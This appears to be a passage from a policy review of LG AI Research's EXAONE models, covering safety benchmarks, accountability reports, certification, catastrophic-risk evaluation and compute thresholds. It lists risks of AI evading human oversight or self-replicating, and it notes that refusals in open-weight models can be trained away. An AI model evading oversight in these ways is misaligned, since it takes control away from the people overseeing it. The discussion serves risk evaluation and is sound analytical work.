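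LG later ran ROK-FORTRESS itself and reported scores of 60.9 for K-EXAONE and 89.5 for K-EXAONE 2.0. LG treats higher scores as better, so it has apparently reversed the scale. If it simply subtracted the risk score from 100, the risk fell from about 39 to 10.5. LG could not have prepared K-EXAONE for this test, because the model came out four months before the study, but it could have prepared K-EXAONE 2.0, since a version of the test data is public. A new set of questions would show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

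The difference between the two benchmarks is also easy to miss in LG's publicity, because LG AI Research announced the average of the two scores, 94.6 for K-EXAONE 2.0 and 89.0 for Qwen3.5. K-EXAONE 2.0 leads Qwen3.5 by 7.8 points on LG's own test and by 3.4 on ROK-FORTRESS.

### Safety information for users

LG publishes more about safety testing in K-EXAONE's technical report than on the page for K-EXAONE 2.0, which gives the two scores and refers readers to a separate report for details. The list of limitations is almost the same for both models. It includes a general warning about inappropriate, biased, incorrect and outdated answers, but leaves out which kinds of attack still work and which of the four domains the model is weakest in. A company building a service on K-EXAONE 2.0 would find those details more useful than the warning.

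K-EXAONE's original licence prohibited illegal use and any use that causes physical, mental, emotional or financial harm, and LG could terminate the agreement if a user broke it. The Apache 2.0 licence of K-EXAONE 2.0 has no such rules. LG still states on the model's page that users may not engage in malicious activities that violate its ethical principles, but it probably could not enforce this through the licence. The old terms would have deterred few people planning a crime, but they gave LG some power over businesses that misused the model.

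### What South Korea's AI Safety Institute has tested

The Korea AI Safety Institute's job is to define and evaluate AI risks that need management at the national level, according to its *AI Safety Assessment*. By August 2026, it had evaluated 42 South Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The article mentions published results only for Kakao's model Kanana. The institute used its own tools to evaluate Kanana, in South Korea's first evaluation of a locally developed model that handles more than text, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*.

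It is not clear whether EXAONE is among the other models, but the institute's researchers did co-write ROK-FORTRESS, a published study that tested K-EXAONE. KT had earlier tested EXAONE 3.5 for bias and hate, but KT is a competitor and that model is much smaller. The published safety scores for K-EXAONE 2.0 come from LG itself, including the one on the outside benchmark. The institute could check that score fairly easily, since it helped design the benchmark and anyone can download the model.

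## What do the accountability reports disclose, and who checks them?

LG AI Research published its first accountability report in January 2024 and has issued one every year since. Most of what outsiders know about its ethics committee and impact assessment comes from these reports. LG staff write them, and the latest contains no statement from an outside verifier.

### How the three reports differ

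The first report's main themes were governance, research and staff engagement, according to LG AI Research. In the second, LG grouped these under the heading "Responsible AI" and added "Inclusive AI", which covers open models, education and international partnerships. The third keeps both headings and adds a chapter on LG's involvement in AI policy. Seven of its 58 pages list LG's 226 risk categories. The impact assessment gets three pages, plus one of staff feedback, compared with two in the first report.

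| | First report | Second report | Third report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Year covered | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Project reviews | Selected projects | More than 70 projects, 229 risks | About 60 projects, 219 risks |
| Staff views | Survey | Survey | Small-group interviews |
| Work on model safety | Research on reducing false answers | Red-team results for EXAONE 3.5 | LG's own benchmark for K-EXAONE |

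LG does not always repeat the previous year's figures, which makes trends hard to follow. The third report leaves out the 2024 totals for projects and risks, so someone who reads only that report can't see that the number of assessed projects fell. It also mentions strong support for AI ethics in earlier staff surveys without giving the scores. LG does compare the completion rate with the previous year's, and it improved slightly. LG also reports that unclear roles and responsibilities made up a larger share of potential risks than the year before.

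The safety results are even harder to compare. *Inclusive AI*, LG AI Research's summary of half of the second report, says the company tested EXAONE 3.5 with both internal and external datasets and published the results. For K-EXAONE, the third report gives a safety score only on LG's own benchmark. The much lower score of K-EXAONE's predecessor, EXAONE 4.0, is missing from the chart in the safety chapter and appears 23 pages later, among charts of mathematics and coding performance, where a reader could easily miss it.

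The reports and related announcements also contain promises that outsiders can check:

| Promise | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report every year | January 2024 | Kept in 2025 and 2026 |
| Present interim results of a UNESCO course in Paris | May 2024 | Kept in February 2025 |
| Release the course by the end of 2025 | May 2024 | Missed, with a new date of May 2026 |
| Promote ethics certification to LG companies and partners | September 2024 | First product certified in September 2025 |
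| Study why practice lags behind conviction | February 2025 | Interviews in March and April 2025 |
| Start a two-track impact assessment in 2026 | February 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Survey all staff again in 2026 | February 2026 | Unconfirmed |

LG and UNESCO are producing the course together as a free online introduction to AI ethics for developers and policymakers. By February 2026, they had settled on ten modules and collected more than 120 examples from 37 countries. LG AI Research expected to launch the course that May, about five months after the original deadline, which LG (2024) announced when the two signed their agreement. That delay is minor for a project of this size. It is unconfirmed whether they met the new date.

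### What the UNESCO page references prove

A table near the end of the third report divides UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI into 25 entries and gives page numbers for each. Readers can use it to find what LG has written on a topic, but a page number doesn't show that LG has met the Recommendation's standard, as the entry for ethical impact assessment illustrates.

That entry covers articles 50 to 53 and refers to pages 15 to 17 and 30. On those pages, LG AI Research describes the five stages of its assessment, gives the results for 2025 and reports what researchers thought of the process. This is good evidence that LG uses the kind of process UNESCO recommends, but much weaker evidence that teams found the most important risks or that their remedies worked, because LG doesn't publish the individual assessments.

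The entry also omits page 43, one of the most useful pages. There, in the chapter on the UNESCO course, LG explains that it has linked the assessment to its project management system, so that a project can't move to the next stage until the team has completed the assessment. This is an important safeguard, although as LG describes it, the system requires only a completed evaluation, not an acceptable level of risk. LG leaves the safeguard out of its main account of the process, and a reader who followed the page references for impact assessment would not find it.

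Other entries are less well supported. For environment and ecosystems, LG cites pages about its principles, risk categories, red teaming and impact assessment, none of which gives figures for energy use or emissions. For health and social well-being, it cites only the three main pages on the impact assessment, which don't discuss health. One page listed for human oversight is about LG Uplus, whose ethics committee had not yet started work.

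LG cites those same three pages on the impact assessment for 17 of the 25 entries. Some repetition is reasonable, since a broad assessment can cover many subjects. The Recommendation mainly addresses governments, and some of its articles fit a technology company poorly, but every entry has at least one page number. The table would be more informative if LG marked some entries "not applicable" or "no activity this year".

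In the English edition, LG says it prepared the report "in accordance with" UNESCO's Recommendation, while in the Korean edition it says the report reflects the Recommendation's content. The Korean wording is more accurate, because the table shows which topics LG has addressed but not whether LG complies with the Recommendation.

### Is LG the only company reporting on the Recommendation?

According to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Releases Ethics Accountability Report*, LG is the only company in the world to have disclosed its implementation of the Recommendation every year since 2023. The article doesn't name a source for this claim or list the companies compared. LG does not repeat it in the third report.

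The claim may be true in a narrow sense. A yearly corporate report that goes through the Recommendation article by article is unusual, partly because few companies have reason to structure their reporting around a document written mainly for governments. But Kakao also reports on AI ethics, and it published its first technology ethics report in December 2023, a month before LG's, according to The Asia Business Daily.

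A test of the claim would start with the other members of UNESCO's Business Council, a group of companies that promotes the Recommendation. When LG joined, the council's members included Microsoft, Salesforce and the Spanish telecom company Telefónica. Even if none of them publishes a similar report, that would only show that LG uses an unusual format, because a company could do more than LG to make its AI safe and report on it under another set of principles.

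### What fills the latest report

Without the introductory pages, chapter dividers and appendices, the third report has 34 pages. The table sorts them by main subject.

| Main subject | Pages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and procedures | 7 | Ethics bodies, risk categories, rules at LG Electronics and LG Uplus |
| Outcomes | 4 | Results of the impact assessment and the safety benchmark |
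| Research summaries | 6 | Detecting AI-generated images |
| Staff views and training | 5 | Interviews, seminars, courses for new employees |
| Outreach and open models | 10 | Education, conferences, EXAONE's performance and downloads |
| Product certification | 2 | LG Electronics' home hub |
| Decisions on particular projects or models | 0 | None |

The research summaries describe six studies on making AI more reliable. One study looked at models that describe videos. Because these models infer the scene from the action, they may say that a person boxing in a library is in a boxing arena. The researchers reduced such errors by having the model process space and time separately. Another team developed a way to recognise AI-generated images without training a new detector for each image generator. LG connects only one of the six studies, on how well models judge their own confidence, to an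 EXAONE model.

The outreach figures mostly measure activity. LG took part in more than 30 meetings on AI governance in 2025 and offers AI education to about 40,000 people a year. These programmes may do a lot of good, particularly for pupils in remote areas, but the figures provide little evidence of whether LG's own models are safe.

LG does report decisions about its organisation, such as setting up the AI Safety Task Force and redesigning the impact assessment. It does not describe a decision to change, delay or stop a particular project for ethical reasons. It says that some remedies remained unfinished because projects were postponed, but not whether an ethical problem caused any of the postponements. Several other things are missing that would help readers judge the process:

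- the number of projects that LG rejected or delayed because of a risk
- incidents in which an EXAONE model or service caused harm, and LG's response
- the cases that the ethics committee heard, and how it decided them
- the severity of the risks that teams had not yet addressed

The number for some of these may be zero. LG could say so, because readers otherwise can't tell a year without incidents from one in which LG chose not to report them.

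### Who checks the figures?

The ethicists Soyoung An and Myoungshin Kim helped write the first report, according to LG AI Research. Ethics staff know the work better than any outsider, but they are also describing the results of their own programme.

The third accountability report has no assurance statement from an outside firm. Many companies ask such a firm to check their sustainability reports. The firm compares a selection of figures with internal records, then publishes a statement explaining what it checked and whether it found errors. UNESCO is LG's partner for the online course, but LG doesn't say it had any role in verifying the report.

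LG Corp., the group's holding company, has had parts of its environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting checked. The 2023 edition of its ESG report lists a third-party verification statement among the appendices. In the 2025 edition, LG says that four group companies, including LG Electronics and LG Chem, have outsiders verify their greenhouse gas emissions every year. These companies belong to South Korea's emissions trading scheme, so regulators need reliable figures. LG AI Research publishes its ethics report voluntarily, and outside verification would be voluntary too.

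LG is also more specific about LG Corp.'s board in the ESG report than it is about its ethics committee. It lists the board members' names, careers and terms of office, and explains that an independent director became chair in March 2026.

LG could have the main figures checked at a modest cost. Its project teams say they carried out about 180 remedies in 2025. A verifier could choose 40 of these at random and ask for evidence, such as a replaced dataset or a signed agreement with a partner. If 12 of the 180 had not been carried out, there would be only about a 4% chance that the sample included none of them. Judging whether teams had overlooked important risks would be much harder, because that takes technical expertise and time with each project.

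Even a basic check would probably catch some inconsistencies. In the third report, LG attributes 8.8 million downloads to all EXAONE models together, but in its summary of that report, LG AI Research attributes them to EXAONE 4.0 32B alone. The summary also gives the ethics seminars a satisfaction score of 5 out of 5, while the report gives them 8.7 out of 10 for practical usefulness. These scores may come from different questions, but LG doesn't explain the difference.

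### What the IEEE certificate covers

The clearest example of outside verification in the third report is the certification of LG ThinQ ON, an LG Electronics hub that lets people control their home appliances by voice. In September 2025, it became the first AI product to receive a certificate from CertifAIEd, IEEE SA's AI ethics programme. LG AI Research assessed the product before IEEE SA made its own checks.

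LG AI Research had become South Korea's first authorised assessor for the programme in 2024. From the start, it planned to promote certification to LG companies as well as to partners elsewhere, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Selected as Ethics Certification Partner*. The process has four steps, as described in IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* and related guides:

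1. The company and the IEEE-authorised experts agree on the scope, complexity and impact of the product.
2. The assessor works out its ethical risks and selects the criteria that apply.
3. The company collects evidence for each criterion, and the assessor gives feedback. The company then submits a "Case for Ethics", a document that explains how the product meets the criteria.
4. A separate certifier reviews this document and the related material, and decides whether to issue the certificate.

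The last step provides independence, because LG AI Research could not award the certificate to its sister company on its own. LG says that IEEE SA carried out a three-stage verification itself, and IEEE SA confirms that it did an independent, multi-stage review.

The assessor still has considerable influence because it selects the criteria and comments on the evidence before the certifier sees it. There is a further conflict of interest because LG Electronics develops its company-wide AI policies with LG AI Research, which may therefore have assessed rules it helped write. An assessor from outside the group would avoid this problem.

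The certificate covers accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias. LG's published findings mostly concern policies and documentation, such as mandatory rules for developers, data protection measures and a user manual that explains what the product can and can't do. On bias, LG mentions preventive measures and adaptation to the Korean language, and says it plans to account for regional differences when the product is sold abroad.

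LG claims that the result ensures "safety exceeding international standards" and that the company has blocked risks such as biased answers in advance, but neither claim follows from the certificate. Good documentation can reduce these risks, but it can't guarantee how a generative AI system will respond to every request. The certificate also applies to only one home product and doesn't validate EXAONE's safety tests or the accountability report.

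LG's report contains only a short table of mostly favourable findings, but more detailed evidence should exist. According to IEEE SA's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process*, the certifier writes an assessment report that shows how far the product meets each criterion and suggests improvements. If LG published the certifier's full report, readers could see where the product only just passed.

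### The value and limits of voluntary reporting

LG began publishing these reports two years before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect. They contain numbers, so outsiders can compare years and find mistakes. For example, LG's completion rate for 2024 doesn't match the number of risks it reported for that year, which outsiders couldn't have noticed if LG had written only that it had made good progress. LG has also published some unflattering information, including unresolved risks and researchers' complaints about the assessment form. These disclosures give people more reason to trust LG than if it had published nothing.

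The main objection to self-reporting is that the company chooses what to measure and how to describe it. Detailed independent criticism of LG's reports is scarce, but South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) has found that the country's companies in general rely mostly on institutional guidelines for fairness and that their practical measures are insufficient. LG's reporting on bias fits this description, since LG said in its first report that it was developing metrics for social bias, but the third gives no results from them.

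LG Electronics already has a process for handling exaggerated marketing claims. Its guidelines set standards for how staff may describe AI products, and closer cooperation between the marketing and legal teams has cut legal reviews from about two weeks to three days. In a similar review of the accountability report, staff could have questioned the safety claim for ThinQ ON and the description of LG's own benchmark as "independent validation".

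## Does the review judge catastrophic risk?

LG AI Research includes catastrophic risks in its list of AI risks and tests whether EXAONE models refuse to help with them. Its public documents do not record a judgement on whether a model has become able to cause catastrophic harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. LG may make such judgements privately, but then outsiders can't see what it tested or what result would have led it to hold a model back.

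### Catastrophic risks on LG's list

Eight of the 226 categories in K-AUT, LG's risk list, describe a catastrophe or something that could lead fairly directly to one. The table paraphrases their descriptions from LG AI Research's report on 2025. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

| Category | Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Development of biological weapons | Universal Human Values | Using AI to develop pathogens or biochemical weapons |
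| Manufacturing of CBRN weapons | Social Safety | Using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Attacks on infrastructure facilities | Social Safety | Using AI to disrupt power grids, telecommunications and similar networks |
| Evasion of human oversight | Future Risk | Blocking or undermining people's ability to monitor and control AI |
| Self-replication and evolution | Future Risk | AI systems extending their own abilities or survival without permission |
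| Neutralization of AGI safety mechanisms | Future Risk | Disabling safety tests during the development of advanced AI |
| Misuse of AI-bioengineering convergence | Future Risk | Combining AI and bioengineering to create biological hazards |
| Risks of artificial general intelligence | Future Risk | Speeding up AGI development without adequate safety measures |

Other readers might count a few more categories, such as those on planning terrorist attacks, writing malicious software and collusion between AI agents. Either way, the list covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the main dangers in the leading AI developers' safety frameworks. The description of the AGI category also mentions existential risks.

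Another category covers developers who disregard safety standards through "indiscriminate distribution of high-risk AI systems" of their own. Publishing a model's weights could fit that description if the model is dangerous enough, and LG would need to test the model's capabilities to find out.

A category on the list is a label with criteria that help a grader judge answers, for example by recognising that an explanation of how to grow a dangerous pathogen is unacceptable. A threat model goes further and describes who might use EXAONE to make a weapon, what they could already do without it, and which step they would probably fail at. For example, a group might know which bacterium it wants but be unable to keep a culture alive. Testers would then focus on whether the model can solve that problem. LG's one-sentence descriptions contain nothing that specific.

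### Present harms before future ones

LG's ethics staff used to put much more weight on harms that had already occurred. *Research aimed at properly understanding the risks of AI* (An, 2024), an article on LG's ethics seminars, argued for concentrating on real problems, "not threats that don't exist". One report discussed there came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, which wanted more attention given to current problems and less to the possibility that AI will drive humanity to extinction. Another was a Google study of 191 cases of deliberate misuse between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the people involved used basic functions of generative AI, for example to impersonate someone or fabricate information, and few needed advanced technical skills.

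This approach makes sense because fraud and fake images have identifiable victims, and a small ethics team that spends its time on speculative dangers will neglect these victims. Records of past incidents also show which remedies work. According to An, LG takes known cases of harm into account in its ethical impact assessment. This probably helps project teams notice familiar problems.

Incident records contain only what has already happened. A search of cases up to March 2024 can't show what people will do with far more capable models released two years later. Catastrophes are also rare, so the first one recorded could be the one that everyone wanted to prevent. For the same reason, engineers who design dams calculate the effects of floods larger than any on record.

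On this point, An partly agreed and wrote that people should prepare for future risks without exaggerating or minimising them too much. LG has since added 36 categories of future risk to its list, so it clearly now considers a wider range of risks. The impact assessment has changed less, and the risks that project teams recorded in 2025 still mostly concerned data, licences and responsibilities.

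### What a score of 96.1% can hide

On KGC-Safety, the benchmark LG built on its list, failing all ten questions about CBRN weapons would lower a model's score by only 0.44 percentage points. A model that failed all 80 questions in the eight categories above and passed everything else would score 96.5%, slightly more than K-EXAONE's 96.1%.

K-EXAONE's total score implies about 88 failed questions. The domain scores in LG AI Research's technical report allow a more exact count, because only one whole number of failures fits each score. These failures add up to 89, which also gives a total score of 96.1% after rounding. The last column shows how many of them could have been in the eight catastrophic categories.

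| Domain | Questions | Failed | Questions in the eight categories | Most that could have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Human Values | 550 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Social Safety | 750 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Korean Sensitivity | 600 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Future Risk | 360 | 18 | 50 | 18 |
| All | 2,260 | 89 | 80 | 48 |

The published scores are therefore consistent with K-EXAONE failing anywhere from 0 to 48 of the 80 questions in the eight most serious categories. It could even have failed all 30 questions about biological weapons, CBRN weapons and attacks on infrastructure, though that is very unlikely because developers usually train models early on to refuse requests about weapons. If the failures were spread evenly within each domain, only three or four would be among the 80 questions. LG could show the actual number by publishing the results for each category, which it should be able to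 calculate from the test it has already run.

The uncertainty is much smaller for K-EXAONE 2.0, which apparently failed no more than five questions in all. So the newer model handles nearly all of LG's questions about catastrophic harm as LG wants. It is still unknown how much the model could help someone who found a way around its refusals.

In its summary of the report, LG AI Research claims that K-EXAONE has a "clear advantage" over many global models in future risk scenarios. K-EXAONE failed 18 questions, compared with 35 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The difference in their answers is real, but it doesn't show that K-EXAONE would be less useful to an attacker.

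### Refusing to help and being able to help

A refusal test checks whether a model turns down a harmful request, while a capability test measures how much the model could help if it cooperated. The results can conflict. A very weak model may fail the refusal test by answering every question about pathogens, but with confident nonsense that is nearly useless to a terrorist. A strong model may refuse every such question and still be able to guide a student through difficult laboratory work once someone removes its refusals.

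Refusals protect less once a model's weights are public, because people who download it can train it to stop refusing.

A thorough capability test for biological weapons usually has these steps:

1. Biologists and security experts write a threat model and identify the steps where an attacker would most need help.
2. Testers prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse, for example by training a copy on harmful requests and cooperative answers.
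3. They test the copy on relevant knowledge and on practical problems, such as finding out why an experiment failed.
4. They compare the results with what people can achieve using a search engine or other available models.
5. They check whether the extra help reaches a threshold that the developer set in advance.

The quickest part is a knowledge test, such as the well-known WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports biology scores of 83.2% for the open-weight model Qwen3.5, 83.4% for Intern-S2 and 78.9% for Gemma 4.

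Qwen3.5 also scored 92.0 on KGC-Safety when LG tested it. The model comes in several sizes, and the two tests may have used different ones. Still, the two scores illustrate how a model family can answer most harmful questions safely while knowing a great deal about hazardous biology. A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge probably can't help much with the harder steps of building a weapon. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practice.

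The same paper tests a safeguard that could still work after a model's weights are published. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, which are made up of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only some of them at a time. The researchers move hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which the developer can then remove. For Qwen3.5, this lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to guessing, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Another technique, RMU, left general knowledge intact but lowered the biology score only to 44.1%. The crudest method lowered the biology score to the level of guessing but ruined the model, reducing its MMLU score to 28.1%.

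K-EXAONE's structure suits this technique, since it has 128 experts and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. The published results don't test the method on K-EXAONE, and a five-point loss in general knowledge would be a serious drawback for a company competing on benchmarks. LG would first need to know how much hazardous knowledge the model has.

K-EXAONE may lack some harmful knowledge that its rivals have. In the technical report, LG AI Research says it makes "every effort" to exclude harmful information from the training data, though it warns that some may remain. If the excluded information includes detailed material on dangerous pathogens, filtering would be a stronger safeguard for an open-weight model than refusals, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. But LG does not define harmful information in the report or describe a test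 that would show whether the filtering worked.

LG measures some abilities related to catastrophic risk. K-EXAONE scored 79.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of postgraduate questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 29.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. These scores help make a first estimate of what the model might be able to do, but they don't cover the particular tasks an attacker would need help with. Software developers and hackers also use overlapping but different skills.

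ROK-FORTRESS, the outside benchmark on which K-EXAONE did poorly, comes closest to a capability test because it measures how much harmful information an answer contains. But it counts a refusal as zero risk, so a good score may mean either that the model lacks the information or that it refuses to give it. K-EXAONE 2.0's improvement on this benchmark could come entirely from more refusals.

### How LG's documents compare with a frontier safety framework

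OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful yardstick because OpenAI has applied it to a model with public weights. The table compares the April 2025 version with what LG has published.

| Part of a determination | OpenAI's framework | LG's public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A list that names similar dangers, with a one-sentence description of each |
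| Capability test | Tests of what the model can do, designed to allow for an attacker getting past its refusals | Tests of harmful answers, plus general tests of science and coding |
| Threshold | In biology, "High" means meaningful help for people with basic training in making a known threat | None for abilities. Each test answer passes or fails |
| Safeguard standard | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | Safety training and filters, with no stated level that they must reach |
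| Recorded judgement | An internal safety group reviews reports on abilities and safeguards, then advises management | Records of project remedies, and a statement that the ethics committee verified K-EXAONE's safety |

LG has completed a good part of the first step, since a threat model starts with deciding which dangers to consider. It also has technical measures that could form part of a safeguard standard. The biggest gap is the lack of a threshold, without which LG could run excellent tests and still have no rule for responding to a bad result. The statement about K-EXAONE shows that someone at LG considered the model's safety before launch, but LG has not published the reasoning or said whether it covered dangerous abilities.

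OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss-120b is one example of how a developer can judge catastrophic risk from an open-weight model. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. Even these copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" threshold in both fields. OpenAI also compared them with other companies' open-weight models, found that gpt-oss-120b might add slightly to what was already available in biology, and decided to release it.

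OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and wanted to publish the model, so it was not a neutral judge. But it explained what it had measured, so critics could dispute the result. K-EXAONE beat gpt-oss-120b in LG's own safety comparison, but OpenAI's kind of test, though much less flattering, is more informative about catastrophic misuse.

No public evidence shows that LG ran a dangerous-capability test or adopted a frontier safety framework in 2026. The safety scores it published for K-EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 all come from tests of whether the models give harmful answers. The questions in a good weapons test are sensitive, so LG could reasonably keep them private, but it could still disclose whether it ran the test, which threshold it used and what it concluded.

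LG has a much smaller safety staff than OpenAI and can't investigate every danger at once, but it could begin with biological weapons. Before its next release, LG could train a copy of the model not to refuse, test it on WMDP and a private set of laboratory problems, and compare the results with those of the best open-weight models already available. It would have to decide beforehand how large an advantage over those models would be unacceptable. This would be a modest first version of a determination, which LG could later extend to cyberattacks and loss of control.

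### Which safety pledge did LG sign?

LG AI Research signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 but was not among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies announced the same week. The two are easy to confuse because both are voluntary and part of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies.

In the business pledge, 14 companies, including LG AI Research, Kakao and Google, made general promises about responsible development, innovation and sharing the benefits of AI. The promises fit well with LG's existing work on education, open models and ethics. They don't commit companies to setting a threshold for dangerous abilities.

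The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding. Their signatories promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The first 16 signatories included two South Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics. The month after signing, Naver published a framework that deals with loss of control and misuse.

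The promise not to deploy would have been the most useful check on LG, because a competitor, a journalist or an employee could have quoted it before a doubtful release. LG didn't sign, but the organisers may not have invited it, since the commitments were meant for leading developers and LG did not publish the weights of a general-purpose model until that August. Signing would not have guaranteed good behaviour, because nobody enforces the commitments and each company chooses its own thresholds.

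LG has remained active in international discussions. LG AI Research's report on 2025 lists a presentation at a workshop of Japan's AI Safety Institute and involvement in a consortium run by the South Korean institute. The list appears in a chapter on LG's contributions to AI governance, which mentions neither pledge.

### Is EXAONE big enough for the law's safety duties?

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets safety duties for very large AI systems, separate from its rules on high-impact uses. Under Article 32, the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. One condition for these duties to apply, set in the act's implementing decree, is that training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

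A common formula gives a good estimate of the computation used to train a language model:

*Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two calculations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model, hence the six. K-EXAONE has 23 billion active parameters, and LG trained it on 11 trillion tokens:

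*6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion ≈ 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations*

LG AI Research gives exactly this figure in the technical report. It is about 1.5% of the legal threshold. The estimate leaves out the later stages of training and the generation of artificial training text, but these would have to take about 65 times as much computation as the estimate covers for K-EXAONE to reach the threshold. Even a calculation that wrongly used all 236 billion parameters would give less than a sixth of the threshold.

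K-EXAONE 2.0 probably also took well under 10²⁶ operations to train. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026), which compares the models in the state programme, lists 37 billion active parameters for it but no number of training tokens. To reach 10²⁶ operations, LG would have had to train it on about 450 trillion tokens, 41 times the 11 trillion used for K-EXAONE. With 11 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

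The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk, and the provider must then evaluate the model and reduce serious risks. K-EXAONE's training used about 15% of that amount. K-EXAONE 2.0 would reach the threshold if it were trained on 45 trillion tokens, which is a very large but possible dataset. LG plans to align its impact assessment with the EU's law, so it has a practical reason to check its next models against this threshold.

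South Korea's duties for very large systems almost certainly don't currently apply to the EXAONE models with public weights, so LG can choose whether to assess their catastrophic risk. Lawmakers chose a compute threshold because it is easy to measure and spares small companies a costly process. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because developers have learned to get more ability out of the same amount of it, and a model can learn from text written by a larger one without repeating the larger model's training.

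### Is a model behind the frontier safe to publish?

A defender of LG could argue that EXAONE is not advanced enough to need a frontier safety framework. The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* of November 2025, which estimated how far the best model from each of several countries trailed GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. According to LG AI Research's account of the results, EXAONE 4.0 was 5.9 months behind, China's best model 5.3 months and France's 7.0. LG cites the figure as proof that it is competitive and does not use it to argue that the model is safe.

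A developer that trails the leaders does have some advantages. The first signs that a new level of ability is dangerous should appear in the leading models, which gives the developer time to react. Its own model also adds less risk if attackers can already download a better one. In January 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave K-EXAONE 32 points on its index of general ability. Six open-weight models scored higher, led by GLM-4.7 with 42.

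But the lag is short and only postpones the question of catastrophic risk, and LG publishes its models' weights. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as having "High" ability in biology as a precaution, without definitive proof, and added filters and monitoring on its own servers. A company that reached the same level six months later and published the weights would not have those protections.

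Taken literally, Microsoft's estimate suggests that LG's models would match GPT-5 in the first half of 2026. LG published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July. The estimate doesn't prove that this model has dangerous abilities in biology, because it comes from general benchmarks and the gap may have grown since. A single number of months also hides large differences between skills. In LG AI Research's own tests, K-EXAONE scored 92.8 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 93.1 in a mathematics competition, but 49.4 to DeepSeek's 73.1 in fixing real software. Its lag in biology could be shorter or longer than either comparison suggests, and LG would have to test for it to find out.

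Every developer except the leader can argue that better models are already available, so a group of companies could pass a dangerous level together, each citing the one ahead. The argument also no longer applies once a developer catches up with the leader, which is LG's stated aim. According to 박, co-head Woohyung Lim said in August 2026 that LG wanted to match or surpass the big technology companies' performance with models of the same size.

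Microsoft's figure is now out of date, and no similar estimate in months is available for LG's models of late 2026. The closest substitute is LG's own comparison of K-EXAONE 2.5, its November test model, with other models. As 황 reported, K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on a test of automating office work, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM 5.3. It scored 78.0 on searching the web for hard-to-find information, against 75.8 for DeepSeek and 79.0 for GLM. LG has therefore roughly caught up with some strong Chinese models at tasks that an AI agent does by itself. The comparison doesn't include the leading closed models from the United States, so it doesn't measure how far LG still is from the frontier.

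How LG made these gains also matters for safety. K-EXAONE 2.0 was more than three times the size of its predecessor, but its average over 24 benchmarks rose only from 63.3 to 70.1 (권 and 서, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*). Further training then produced K-EXAONE 2.5, apparently with a much larger gain. On the same type of web search, for example, the original K-EXAONE had scored only 31.4 in January, though the test conditions may have differed.

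LG had already published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0 before this extra training. Outsiders with enough computing power and skill could also train their copies further, for purposes LG would not accept. A capability test of the released version would have underestimated what the model could do after such training, which is why OpenAI trained its copies of gpt-oss-120b further before testing them. LG would need to do the same with the frontier-class model it aims to complete by January 2027. It published the weights of both models it entered in the first two rounds of the state programme, and if it does so again, it can no longer rely on its model being behind the frontier.

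## Who can stop an EXAONE release?

LG AI Research has not stated who approves the release of a finished EXAONE model or who can refuse it. It has explained what holds up a project with an unfinished assessment and who makes the final decision on a legally risky dataset.

### Who approves a release?

LG's announcements present a release as a decision of the whole laboratory. *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개* (2024) says LG AI Research "decided" to publish a small version of EXAONE 3.0 for research because of its performance and low cost. When the laboratory published K-EXAONE 2.0 two years later, co-head Woohyung Lim spoke for it. In 권 and 서's report, he discussed the achievement of building such a large model in South Korea, but not how LG had approved its release.

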